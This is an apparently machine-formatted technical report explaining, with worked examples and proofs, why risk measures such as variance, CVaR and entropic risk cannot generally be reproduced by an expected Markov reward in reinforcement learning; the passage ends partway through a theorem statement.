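# Why risk measures cannot be expressed as expected Markov reward

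## Rewards, returns and three ways to measure risk

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to act. A designer assigns a number, the reward, to each situation and action, and the learning algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward on average. An average does not show how widely outcomes vary, so researchers in finance, operations research and control also use risk measures, which score the whole distribution of outcomes. In general, a designer cannot reproduce a risk measure by changing the reward and keeping the ordinary learning algorithm. For variance, conditional value-at-risk and entropic risk, three common risk measures, there are problems in which no reward of this kind ranks the agent's possible behaviours as the risk measure does.

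### States, policies and the return

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. At every step the environment is in one of finitely many states, the agent picks an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property. A Markov reward is a number r(s,a) that likewise depends only on the current state s and action a. The model also has a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, and a reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t.

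For example, a courier robot might start at a depot and choose between the main road and a shortcut, with a reward of 0 for either choice. The main road always gets it to the customer on time. The shortcut gets it there early half the time and leaves it stuck in traffic the other half. In each of these three states the robot has only one action, which gives a reward of 2 if it is on time, 4 if it is early and 0 if it is stuck. The run then moves to an end state, where the reward is always 0.

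A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state, though it may randomise, and history-dependent if it may use everything the agent has seen so far. For the courier, a stationary policy is specified by one number p, the probability of taking the shortcut.

The return G is the discounted sum of the rewards along one run: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The courier's payment arrives one step late, so with γ = 0.5 it counts for half. Discounts in practice are usually 0.9 or more, but 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple. The main road always gives a return of 1, and the shortcut gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. A policy therefore produces a return distribution, which is the probability of each value of G. Under the policy p, G is 1 with probability 1 − p, 0 with probability p/2, and 2 with probability p/2.

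The expected return is 1 for every p, so maximising the mean does not favour either road. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses cases like this, with equal means but very different risks, to motivate distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the whole distribution of G and can recover the mean from it. The agent still needs a criterion for choosing between distributions.

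### The reward hypothesis

Given two random returns, the usual choice is the one with the higher mean. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) traces the general form of this rule to Richard Sutton, who hypothesised in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The paper works out which axioms a preference must satisfy for some reward to represent it, but neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis.

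The word "expected" in Sutton's sentence is the one that matters for risk. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 or 0 with equal chance. The second has the higher mean, 5.5, but plenty of people would still prefer the first. How reasonable that preference is depends on how many times the agent faces the choice. Over thousands of independent deliveries, the courier company ends up with close to the average per trip, and may well be content with that. The average is less useful to a patient, who goes through a course of treatment only once. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) names medical treatment, finance, operations research and transportation as fields in which the expected return does not capture what users need.

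### Variance, CVaR and entropic value

A risk measure turns a random outcome into a single number. The measures below are all what *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls law-invariant, meaning that the number depends only on the probability distribution of the return. Two policies with the same return distribution therefore get the same score, even if they behave differently.

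Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, Var[G] = E[(G − E[G])²]. It is 0 for the main road and 1 for the shortcut, where every outcome lies 1 from the mean. Minimising variance alone would be a strange goal, since a robot that never delivers anything has a variance of 0. The usual objective is therefore the variance-penalised mean, E[G] − λVar[G], where λ > 0 sets how heavily variance is penalised. The main road scores 1 and the shortcut scores 1 − λ. In the example with 5 against 11 or 0, the gamble has the higher mean but a variance of 30.25, so the certain 5 scores higher for any λ above about 0.017.

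Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It is also called expected shortfall, tail value-at-risk or superquantile. At α = 50%, the main road scores 1. The shortcut scores 0, because the worst half of its runs are the ones where the robot gets stuck.

The definition of CVaR needs some care when α splits a group of equal outcomes. At α = 75%, the worst three quarters of the shortcut's runs include all the stuck ones and half of the early ones, so their average is (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2)/0.75, or about 0.67. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) handles this correctly by defining CVaR as the average of the quantiles over all levels from 0 to α. *R2L* (2025) defines it as the mean of the returns at or below the α-quantile. Here the 75% quantile is 2, so that mean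 includes every run and equals 1. The two definitions agree when the return distribution is continuous, but examples with a few discrete outcomes need the first.

Sign conventions also vary. Many authors measure costs, so the bad outcomes are in the upper tail, as in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In this report, higher is better for everything except variance itself.

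The entropic value is −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βG)], with β > 0 for an agent that dislikes risk. The exponential grows quickly as G falls, so bad outcomes weigh heavily in the average. Taking the logarithm and dividing by −β converts the average back into units of return, so a certain return of 1 has a value of 1 for any β. For the shortcut with β = 1, exp(−G) is 1 when the robot is stuck and 0.135 when it is early. The average is 0.568, and minus its logarithm is 0.566, so an agent with this objective would prefer any certain return above 0.566 to the shortcut. With β = 0.1 the shortcut's value is 0.950, close to the mean, and with β = 5 it is 0.139, close to the worst outcome.

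The table compares the scores. In the last column, the payment for an early delivery is 20 instead of 4 and everything else stays the same, so the shortcut returns 0 or 10.

| | Main road: 1 for certain | Shortcut: 0 or 2 | Improved shortcut: 0 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Variance | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Variance-penalised mean, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −7.5 |
| CVaR at 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
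| Entropic value, β = 1 | 1 | 0.566 | 0.693 |

All three risk-averse scores rank the main road above the original shortcut, but they respond differently when only the shortcut's good outcome improves. The variance-penalised mean falls steeply, because variance includes deviations above the mean as well as below it. CVaR at 50% does not change, because the improvement lies outside the worst half of outcomes. The entropic value rises a little, but with β = 1 it stays below ln 2 (about 0.693) however large the good return becomes.

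*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) draws the same contrast between CVaR, which concerns the tail, and variance, which concerns the overall spread. It gives a practical reason for using variance despite its faults: engineers in manufacturing and process control already think in terms of process variability and want one parameter they can interpret. It objects to exponential objectives because β has no direct meaning in terms of variance and because the values can grow exponentially with β, which causes numerical trouble. The first objection is fair for large β, but for small β the entropic value is approximately E[G] − (β/2)Var[G], so β is twice the weight on variance.

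### What it means for a reward to express a preference

Suppose a designer has chosen one of these measures and wants a new Markov reward r′ whose expected discounted sum does the same job. "The same job" can mean at least three things, and whether such a reward exists depends on which one the designer means.

The weakest requirement on a reward function is that it makes the desired policy optimal. If that policy is deterministic and stationary, a simple reward is enough: 1 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes in the current state, and 0 otherwise. No policy can receive more than 1 per step, so the discounted total is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The desired policy receives exactly that, and any policy with some chance of deviating in a state it reaches has a lower expected total. Skalse and Abate use the same construction with rewards of 0 and −1 instead, which lowers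 every policy's total by the same constant.

A Markov reward cannot always make exactly the desired behavior optimal when the target is something other than a single deterministic policy. No Markov reward makes an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors the only optimal policy, because if the mixture is optimal, so is always playing any one of the three moves. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a related example with two states and two actions. The designer accepts every deterministic policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. Any Markov reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally optimal also makes the fourth optimal.

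The larger problem with the trivial reward is that the designer can only write it down after finding the cautious policy some other way. And if the best policy depends on how much reward the agent has collected so far, as it can under a risk measure, there is no stationary policy to prescribe.

A stronger requirement is that r′ reproduces the whole policy ordering, so that for any two policies, the first has a lower expected return under r′ exactly when the risk measure scores it as worse. Skalse and Abate adopt this standard because training rarely reaches the optimum. In a robotics problem, for instance, nobody expects the algorithm to find the globally best policy, and the policy it does find depends on how the reward ranks the imperfect policies it encounters during training. Subramani, Williams and colleagues choose policy orderings for the same reason in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification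 Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

A grid world that Abel and colleagues discuss shows how a reward can identify the best policy but rank other policies badly. The agent walks on a grid of four squares by three, with one wall, one goal and one fire, and the run ends at the goal or in the fire. The task "reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour but doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing at the start for ever. Most designers would say it is. The trivial reward pays 1 for each step that follows the prescribed route and nothing for any other step. The end states also pay 1 per step, since the agent can do nothing wrong there. A policy that follows the route most of the way and then turns into the fire therefore loses only the reward for its few wrong steps, while a policy that stays at the start by bumping against the edge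 of the grid for ever collects nothing. The trivial reward thus ranks the best policy first, but it also ranks walking into the fire above standing still.

In the courier's problem, by contrast, the trivial reward orders the policies correctly. It gives 1 for the main road, 0 for the shortcut and 1 in every later state, where the robot has only one action. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, the expected return under this reward is 2 − p, which falls as p rises. The variance-penalised mean is 1 − λp, CVaR at 50% is 1 − p, and the entropic value also falls steadily as p rises. All three therefore order the policies, both deterministic and randomised, as the reward does. The example is easy because it has only one choice, between two roads with the same mean, and in some other environments no Markov reward gives the right ordering.

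The strongest requirement is that one reward gets the ordering right in every environment with the same states and actions. Suppose the city widens the shortcut, so that the robot always arrives early and gets a return of 2. The shortcut now scores 2 and the main road 1 under the variance-penalised mean, CVaR and the entropic value, but the reward designed to favour the main road still ranks it first. The designer could write another reward, but only after learning how the traffic had changed. Skalse and Abate object to such rewards because they require detailed knowledge of the environment, when much of the point of reinforcement learning is to specify a task for an environment that nobody has fully mapped. Bowling and colleagues likewise define a goal as a preference over histories that makes no reference to the environment.

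Subramani and colleagues use a weaker reading of "every environment". They ask whether each environment has some Markov reward that reproduces the desired ordering, and the reward may differ between environments. A single environment in which no Markov reward produces the right ordering is a counterexample under both readings, so an impossibility proof needs only one.

The comparison also needs a rule about what the designer may change besides the reward. Skalse and Abate keep the states, actions, transitions, starting distribution and discount factor fixed. Subramani and colleagues let the designer choose the discount factor along with the reward. This report follows the stricter rule until the section on entropic risk, where the discount factor may change, and the section on accumulated reward, where the state is enlarged. Without any such rule, the designer could make the state record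 the whole history, and a Markov reward could then depend on everything that had happened.

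## The proof from state-action frequencies

With the states, actions, transitions, starting distribution and discount factor fixed, the designer can change only the rewards r(s,a). The expected return is the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy takes action a in state s. Two policies with the same frequency for every state-action pair therefore have the same expected return under every Markov reward, even if one is much riskier than the other.

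### Expected return as a weighted sum

The occupancy measure of a policy, written d(s,a), is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s:

d(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Visits are discounted in the same way as rewards. In the courier's problem, with γ = 0.5 and a probability p of taking the shortcut, d is 1 − p for the main road and p for the shortcut. The robot reaches the next state one step later, so d is 0.5(1 − p) for being on time and 0.25p each for being early and being stuck. The end state accounts for the remaining 0.5.

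The expected return J(π) of a policy π follows from d in two steps. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and the expected reward at step t is the sum of r(s,a) over all states and actions, weighted by their probabilities at that step:

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)] = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s,a)

Since r(s,a) does not depend on t, it can move outside the sum over time, and what remains inside is d(s,a):

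J(π) = Σₛ,ₐ d(s,a) r(s,a)

Changing the order of the sums is valid because the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. For the courier, the formula gives 2 × 0.5(1 − p) + 4 × 0.25p + 0 × 0.25p = 1, which is the expected return calculated earlier.

Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same formula with d multiplied by 1 − γ, so that its entries add up to 1. If every run stopped with probability 1 − γ at each step, the scaled d(s,a) would be the probability that the run stopped just as the agent took action a in state s. The scaling multiplies every policy's score by the same constant, so it doesn't change the ordering of policies.

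Skalse and Abate describe the formula as a composition of two maps. The policy and the environment determine a point d in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. The reward defines a linear function that scores this point, and the designer controls only this function.

### Which occupancy measures are possible

An agent can only act in a state after getting there, so not every list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The visits to each state have to balance:

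Σₐ d(s,a) = μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability that a run starts in s, and P(s|s′,a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′. The left side is the discounted number of visits to s. The right side counts the same visits by origin. Either the run started in s, or the agent moved there from the previous state, in which case the visit is multiplied by an extra factor of γ. No run starts in the courier's early state, and the shortcut leads there half the time, so the discounted number of visits to it is 0.5 × 0.5 × p = 0.25p.

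These equations, called the Bellman flow constraints, are linear in d. Adding them up over all states shows that the entries of d total 1/(1 − γ). The constraints, together with the requirement that no entry of d is negative, define a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces, like a polygon or a cube but usually in many more dimensions. The courier's polytope is a line segment. At one end the robot always takes the main road, and at the other it always takes the shortcut.

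Every point of the polytope belongs to a stationary policy, and recovering that policy takes one division:

π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σₐ′ d(s,a′)

In each state, the agent takes each action in proportion to its share of the visits to that state. Once these action probabilities are fixed, the flow constraints become linear equations in the total visits to each state, one equation per state, and with γ below 1 they have exactly one solution. Both the totals in d and the totals that the new policy produces solve these equations, so they are equal. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restates Puterman's textbook version of this correspondence and notes that the policy can do anything in states it never reaches, where the division would be 0/0.

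History-dependent policies add no new points to the polytope. The flow constraints rely only on the environment's Markov property, which holds however the agent chooses its actions. The occupancy measure of a history-dependent policy therefore lies in the same polytope, and dividing each state-action frequency by the total frequency of its state gives a stationary policy with the same frequencies. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) states that history-dependent and stationary policies have the same set of occupancy measures. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) covers environments with infinitely many states.

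For example, suppose there is one state and two actions. The agent picks either action with equal probability at the first step, then takes action 1 forever. With γ = 0.5, the expected discounted count is 1.5 for action 1 and 0.5 for action 2. The stationary policy that takes action 1 with probability 0.75 at every step has the same discounted frequencies, but it keeps taking action 2 occasionally, which the original agent never does after the first step.

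The correspondence can fail without discounting. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) gives a counterexample in which the same agent, now undiscounted, takes action 1 infinitely often and action 2 an average of 0.5 times. No stationary policy matches this, because a stationary policy takes action 2 either never or infinitely often in expectation. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) shows that the correspondence holds again for undiscounted problems if the expected number of steps before a run ends is finite. For problems with a fixed number of steps, *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) counts the visits at each time step separately. The matching policy may then depend on the time step as well as the state, and the expected total is still a weighted sum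 of frequencies.

An agent that maximises expected return never needs to remember the past or randomise, because a linear score on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners correspond to deterministic stationary policies. The best policy can be found by solving a linear program, which computers do quickly. These same facts are an obstacle for a designer who cares about risk, because an agent that remembers the past can have a very different return distribution from the stationary policy with the same frequencies.

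### Why nonlinearity alone proves nothing

Expected Markov reward is linear in d and risk measures are not, but this difference alone does not prove that risk measures are inexpressible. The objective exp(J) is also not linear in d, yet it ranks all policies exactly as J does, so the original reward expresses it. For this reason, when Skalse and Abate characterise which combinations of several rewards a single reward can express, they count any strictly monotonic function of a linear score as linear.

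The entropic value in the courier's problem is a less artificial example. With β = 1, it equals −ln(0.368 + 0.200p), which is a curve in p. The trivial reward's score is a straight line in p, but it orders the policies in the same way, because the curvature affects the distances between policies and not their order.

A function that is not strictly increasing changes the ordering. Subramani and colleagues consider an objective that equals 1 if a policy's expected return is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the expected return is the probability p of taking some action. The objective then ranks p = 0.6 and p = 0.9 equally, both above p = 0.1. A linear function of p that has the same value at 0.6 and 0.9 must be constant, so no Markov reward produces this ordering.

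A valid proof has to use properties of the ordering itself. A score that is linear in d forces two kinds of tie. Two policies with the same d have equal scores. And if one policy's d is halfway between those of two others, its score is halfway between theirs, so if those two tie, all three tie. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores preserves both kinds of tie, so no Markov reward can order policies the same way as a risk measure that breaks either one.

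### Equal frequencies, different risks

Suppose a run starts with a fair coin toss. Heads puts the agent in state H, which gives a reward of 1, and tails puts it in state T, which gives a reward of 0. The agent has no choice to make in either state, and both lead to state C, where it picks 1 or 0 and the run ends. Picking 1 gives a reward of 1/γ, which adds 1 to the return after one step of discounting. Picking 0 gives no reward.

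The agent could pick the opposite of the coin (0 after heads, 1 after tails), the same as the coin, or a number at random. Whichever of these it does, it visits H and T half the time each, and in C it picks 1 half the time. The occupancy measure is therefore the same for all three policies: 0.5 for each of H and T, and γ/2 for each of the two choices in C. Under any Markov reward r′, each policy has the expected return

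½r′(H) + ½r′(T) + (γ/2)[r′(C,1) + r′(C,0)]

plus whatever r′ pays in the end state, which is also the same for all of them. The return distributions are nevertheless quite different.

| Choice in C | Return | Mean | Variance | CVaR at 50% | Entropic value, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of the coin | always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| At random | 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½, ¼ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.760 |
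| Same as the coin | 0 or 2, equally likely | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.566 |

Choosing the opposite of the coin cancels its effect, and matching the coin doubles it. The variance-penalised mean, CVaR and the entropic value all rank choosing the opposite first, choosing at random second and matching the coin last. Every Markov reward gives the three policies the same expected return, so none can reproduce this ranking.

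Choosing a different fixed discount factor would not help, and neither would letting the reward depend on the time step, because at every step the three policies have the same probability of each state and action. (A discount that differed between the step from H and the step from T would break the tie, and this is what later rescues entropic risk.)

Recovering a stationary policy from d by division turns both "opposite" and "same" into the random choice, because each picks 1 in half of its visits to C. The mean stays the same, but replacing "opposite" with the random choice raises the variance from 0 to 0.5.

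Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, use almost the same environment, but to show that some policies do better when they can use more information. Their agent can decline a gamble and end with 0, or accept it, receive a random reward of 0 or 1, and then choose whether to add another 1. They ask for the highest mean an agent can get with zero variance. An agent that sees only the state and the time has to decline, so it gets 0. If the agent also knows what it has received so far, it can accept the gamble and add 1 only when it received 0, which gives it a total of 1 every time.

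The variance is Var[G] = E[G²] − (E[G])², where E[G²] and E[G] are both linear in the probabilities of whole runs. Even without the squared mean, E[G²] cannot be written as an expected Markov reward. In the coin example, E[G²] is 1 for choosing the opposite of the coin, 1.5 for choosing at random and 2 for choosing the same as the coin, although d is the same in all three cases. Linearity in the probabilities of whole runs is a much weaker property than linearity in state-action frequencies.

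Always picking 1 returns 2 after heads and 1 after tails. For CVaR at 50% and the entropic value, this policy is at least as good as any other, and the original reward makes it optimal. In those cases the example shows that no Markov reward can reproduce the ordering of policies, but a reward can still express the best policy. Under the variance-penalised mean, always picking 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25λ, because its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.25, while picking the opposite of the coin scores 1. When λ is above 2, picking the opposite is therefore the best policy, and picking the same is the worst. Any Markov reward that makes the best policy optimal then makes the worst one optimal too.

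With such a λ, the agent turns down a free payment after heads to keep its total from varying. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn more generally that an agent that has done unexpectedly well early on may seek losses later. Many designers would take that as a reason to avoid variance as an objective, and so would not regret that rewards cannot express it.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis also prove that finding low-variance policies is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast algorithm that works in every case. In their construction, half the runs end immediately with a total reward of 0. In the other half, the agent passes through n states, and in the i-th state it chooses whether to gain or lose a fixed amount rᵢ. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel. With the amounts 3, 5 and 8, the agent can gain 3 and 5 and lose 8, but for long lists nobody knows a fast method that always finds choices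 that cancel or shows that none exist.

The trivial reward for the least-variance policy in this construction is just as hard to find. If a fast general algorithm could compute it from the description of the environment, a linear program would then find the policy and quickly solve the sign problem.

### Stationary policies only

The coin argument works only if the agent remembers how the coin fell. Common algorithms such as Q-learning produce stationary policies, which depend only on the current state, and in C that state no longer shows how the coin fell. For this reason, Subramani and colleagues restrict their comparison to stationary policies. They also prove that two stationary policies have the same occupancy measure only if they produce the same probability distribution over runs. Dividing as before recovers the action probabilities from d in every state the policy visits, and those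 probabilities, together with the environment, determine the distribution over runs. Stationary policies with equal frequencies therefore have equal risk, so the proof has to use the other kind of tie.

Take an environment with two states, A and B, which the agent always visits in that order. In each it can take a payment or leave it. The payment is 1 in A and 1/γ in B, so each adds exactly 1 to the return. A stationary policy is a pair (p,q), where p is the probability of taking the payment in A and q the probability of taking it in B. The occupancy measure has the entries p and 1 − p for the two actions in A, and γq and γ(1 − q) for those in B. The expected return under any Markov reward r′ is therefore

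J′(p,q) = c + up + vq

where c, u and v are constants that depend on r′. In particular, the policy (½,½) always gets the average of the scores of (1,0) and (0,1).

The policies (1,0) and (0,1) each take exactly one payment, so both return 1 with certainty and tie under all three risk-averse objectives. The policy (½,½) takes neither, one or both, and returns 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. This is the same distribution as the random choice after the coin, so its variance is 0.5, its CVaR at 50% is 0.5 and its entropic value is 0.760. All three objectives therefore rank (½,½) strictly below the other two policies. To match any of these rankings, a Markov reward must tie (1,0) with (0,1), but then it must also tie (½,½) with them.

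The exact tie shortens the argument, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Suppose B's payment adds 1.1 instead of 1. Then (1,0) returns 1, (0,1) returns 1.1, and (½,½) has a mean of 1.05. The variance-penalised mean of (½,½) is about 0.77 with λ = 0.5, its CVaR at 50% is 0.5, and its entropic value is about 0.79. So (½,½) is still below both of the others on all three measures, whereas a linear score has to put it between them.

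The policy (½,½) tosses a separate coin in each state. An agent could instead toss one coin at the start to choose between (1,0) and (0,1), and its return would then be exactly 1 every time. Both ways of acting have the same occupancy measure, so they have the same expected return under every Markov reward.

The agent's own choices are the only source of randomness in this environment. A designer might reasonably say that this randomness doesn't matter, because the finished system will follow a deterministic policy. If p and q can only be 0 or 1, only four policies remain. Their returns are certain, at 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the original reward already ranks them correctly. Whether the impossibility result still holds for deterministic stationary policies depends on the environment and the risk measure.

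### When variance is expressible

Suppose again that the agent visits A and then B whatever it does, but its actions now include gambles. In A it can choose to receive nothing, or accept a gamble that adds 0 or 10 to the return with equal chance. In B it can choose a certain 0.4, or a gamble that adds 0 or 2. The gambles are independent, and the amounts in B already include the discount. There are four deterministic stationary policies.

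| Choice in A | Choice in B | Variance | Variance-penalised mean, λ = 0.5 | Entropic value, β = 1 | CVaR at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 for certain | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Nothing | 0 or 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.566 | 0 |
| 0 or 10 | 0.4 for certain | 25 | −7.1 | 1.093 | 0.4 |
| 0 or 10 | 0 or 2 | 26 | −7.0 | 1.259 | 1 |

The variance of a sum of independent amounts is the sum of their variances, so the gamble in A adds 25 to the variance and the gamble in B adds 1, whatever the agent does elsewhere. If σ²(s,a) is the variance of the amount received for taking action a in state s, and there is no discounting, the Markov reward −σ²(s,a) sums to −Var[G], so a Markov reward can express variance among these policies.

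With discounting, a payment t steps from the start adds γ²ᵗσ²(s,a) to the variance, because variance scales with the square of the amount. The discount factor supplies only one of the two factors of γᵗ. Since the agent reaches each state at a known time, the designer can include the other in the reward, making it −γᵗσ²(s,a). To express the variance-penalised mean, the designer multiplies this reward by λ and adds the expected payment. Entropic values of independent amounts also add, so a similar reward works for the entropic value here.

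All the conditions are necessary. In the original courier's problem, every payment is a fixed number, so σ² is zero everywhere, but the shortcut has a variance of 1 because chance decides which state the robot reaches. In the environment with the policies (p,q), σ² is also zero everywhere, but (½,½) has a variance of 0.5 because the agent randomises. After the coin toss, the agent's choices in C are deterministic, but they depend on how the coin fell, so the two payments are not independent.

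A related exception applies when the policies being compared all have the same mean. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Xia, 2017) minimises variance among policies with a given mean performance and shows that this is equivalent to an ordinary decision problem with a new reward and a new discounted criterion. This is easiest to see when the expected return from every state is fixed. The variance of the return then has two parts. The first is the variance of the next state's expected return, which depends only on the current state and action and so can serve as a reward. The second is the variance that remains after the next state, multiplied by γ².

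This does not contradict the coin example, where all three policies have an overall mean of 1. If an agent picks the opposite of the coin, its expected return from C is 0 after heads and 1 after tails, so it depends on the coin.

CVaR is not expressible even for the four policies in the table, which are all deterministic and stationary. If the agent accepts nothing in A, the certain 0.4 in B gives a higher CVaR than the gamble (0.4 against 0). If it accepts the gamble in A, the gamble in B gives the higher CVaR (1 against 0.4). A Markov reward assigns one number to each choice in A and one to each choice in B, then adds them with the discount applied to B. The ranking of the choices in B is therefore the same whatever the agent chose in A, so a Markov reward can't reproduce the CVaR column.

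The preference changes because CVaR averages only the worst half of the runs. After a safe choice in A, those are the runs in which B's gamble fails, so the gamble contributes 0. After a gamble in A, they are the runs in which that gamble fails. These include good and bad outcomes in B equally, so B's gamble contributes its mean, which is 1.

*Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) shows the same thing in terms of frequencies. It expresses CVaR as an ordinary weighted sum of costs, with a distorted occupancy measure in place of d. The distorted measure counts only the visits that occur in the worst runs, scaled up by 1/α so that they form a full probability distribution. Which runs are the worst depends on the policy, so although the formula looks linear, the same action in the same state can have different weights under two policies with the same d.

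### Objectives that depend only on the occupancy measure

Some objectives depend only on d but are nonlinear in it. The usual example is the entropy of the states an agent visits, which designers maximise to encourage exploration. Entropy is higher when the visits are spread more evenly. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms and stays there. Always choosing the left room and always choosing the right room give the same entropy, and choosing at random gives more. Any Markov reward that gives the first two policies the same expected return also gives the random policy that return, so no Markov reward expresses this objective.

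Once history-dependent policies are allowed, risk measures also fail because they are not functions of the occupancy measure at all, linear or otherwise. After the coin toss, the three policies have the same occupancy measure, so they have the same expected Markov reward. This tie is correct for the entropy of their visits, which is also the same, but wrong for their risk, which differs.

The distinction affects which algorithms a designer can use. Milosevic and Scherf show how to optimise objectives of the form f(d) with a reward that changes during training. At each stage, the reward for a state and action is the derivative of f with respect to d(s,a) at the current policy. For the entropy of state-action visits, this reward is −(log d(s,a) + 1), which is highest for the state-action pair the agent currently visits least often. They argue that widely used actor-critic methods, which improve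 the policy in small steps, need little modification to work with this reward. Q-learning does not work without changes.

No function f of this kind exists for a risk measure over history-dependent policies, but one does exist over stationary policies, because there d determines the return distribution. In the environment with the policies (p,q), the variance-penalised mean is p + q − λ[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)], and the local reward for taking A's payment rather than leaving it is 1 − λ(1 − 2p). With λ = 2, this is −0.6 when p is 0.1 and 2.6 when p is 0.9. An agent that seldom takes the payment therefore learns to take it even less, while one that usually takes it learns to take it always, and no fixed reward could have both effects.

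The random agent in the two-room example visits the rooms evenly only when its visits are averaged over many runs. In any single run, it sees just one room. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, compare a function of the average frequencies, F(E[d]), with the average of the same function over the frequencies of individual runs, E[F(d)]. The two are equal when F is linear, as it is for ordinary rewards. They generally differ for exploration, imitation of an expert and risk-averse objectives, and a policy that is best by one standard can be clearly worse by the other.

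When the designer judges a batch of n runs by their pooled frequencies, the possible loss from optimising the wrong version shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This possible loss is largest when only one run counts. Mutti and colleagues give the example of a trading strategy that an investor deploys once.

The return G of a single run is a linear function of that run's discounted frequencies, so the same comparison applies to risk. For example, the objective −(G − 1)² penalises any deviation from a return of 1. It is 0 for all three policies when computed from the average frequencies after the coin toss, since each policy has a mean return of 1. Computing the objective for each run and then averaging gives 0 for the policy that chooses the opposite of the coin, −0.5 for the one that chooses at random and −1 for the one that matches the coin.

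## Why a concave utility of the return cannot be built into the reward

Economists usually model risk aversion with a concave utility function, which rises less steeply as the amount grows. Most people would take a certain $900,000 over a 50% chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth $1,000,000 on average. A square-root utility reproduces that preference because it gives the certain amount a utility of about 949 and the gamble an expected utility of about 707. Skalse and Abate, who use these amounts as their example, ask whether a designer can model risk aversion this way in reinforcement learning. The agent would maximise E[f(G)], the expected utility of the return G, for some concave f, while the learning algorithm still added up a Markov reward.

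In the coin toss environment, no Markov reward can reproduce the ranking given by a strictly concave utility f. Picking the opposite of the coin scores f(1), while picking the same scores the average of f(0) and f(2), which is lower. Every Markov reward values the two policies equally. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result without using probabilities. Unless the discount factor is very low, a Markov reward that ranks all certain outcomes correctly cannot also express risk aversion.

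### A concave function at each step

Applying f to each reward as it arrives makes the agent dislike uneven rewards over time, which is different from disliking risk. Take f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) with no discounting. Rewards of 1 and 1 then score 0.632 + 0.632 = 1.264, while rewards of 2 and 0 score 0.865, even though both sequences total 2 and neither involves chance.

The new reward can even make the agent choose the riskier policy. Suppose one policy always receives 2 and then 0, while another receives 1 and then 1 with probability 0.75 and nothing otherwise. The first policy's total is never lower than the second's, so no risk-averse agent that cares about the total would choose the second. But under the new reward, the second policy's expected total is 0.75 × 1.264 = 0.948, while the first's is 0.865.

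Choosing a different function for each step's reward would not help either, because for many utilities the right choice depends on what the agent has already collected. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility, again undiscounted, has collected w and can now take a certain 1 or a gamble that pays 0 or 3 with equal chance. It compares ln(w + 1) with ½[ln w + ln(w + 3)], and the gamble is better exactly when w is above 1. A Markov reward assigns one number to the certain payment and one to the gamble, whatever w is, so it cannot make the preference depend on w. Skalse and Abate offer the same intuition for their theorem. That intuition does not fit exponential utility, where the amount already collected multiplies the utility of every later outcome by the same factor and so does not affect the choice. Exponential utility fails because a Markov reward can add to the value of later outcomes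 but cannot multiply it.

### The theorem and its proof

A trajectory is an infinite sequence of state-action pairs. The theorem concerns two Markov rewards, R₁ and R₂, with the same states, actions and discount factor γ, and it compares their returns G₁ and G₂ on all such sequences, including those that a particular environment makes impossible. Suppose γ is at least 0.5 and the two rewards rank all trajectories alike, so that for any trajectories ξ and ξ′,

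G₁(ξ) ≤ G₁(ξ′) exactly when G₂(ξ) ≤ G₂(ξ′).

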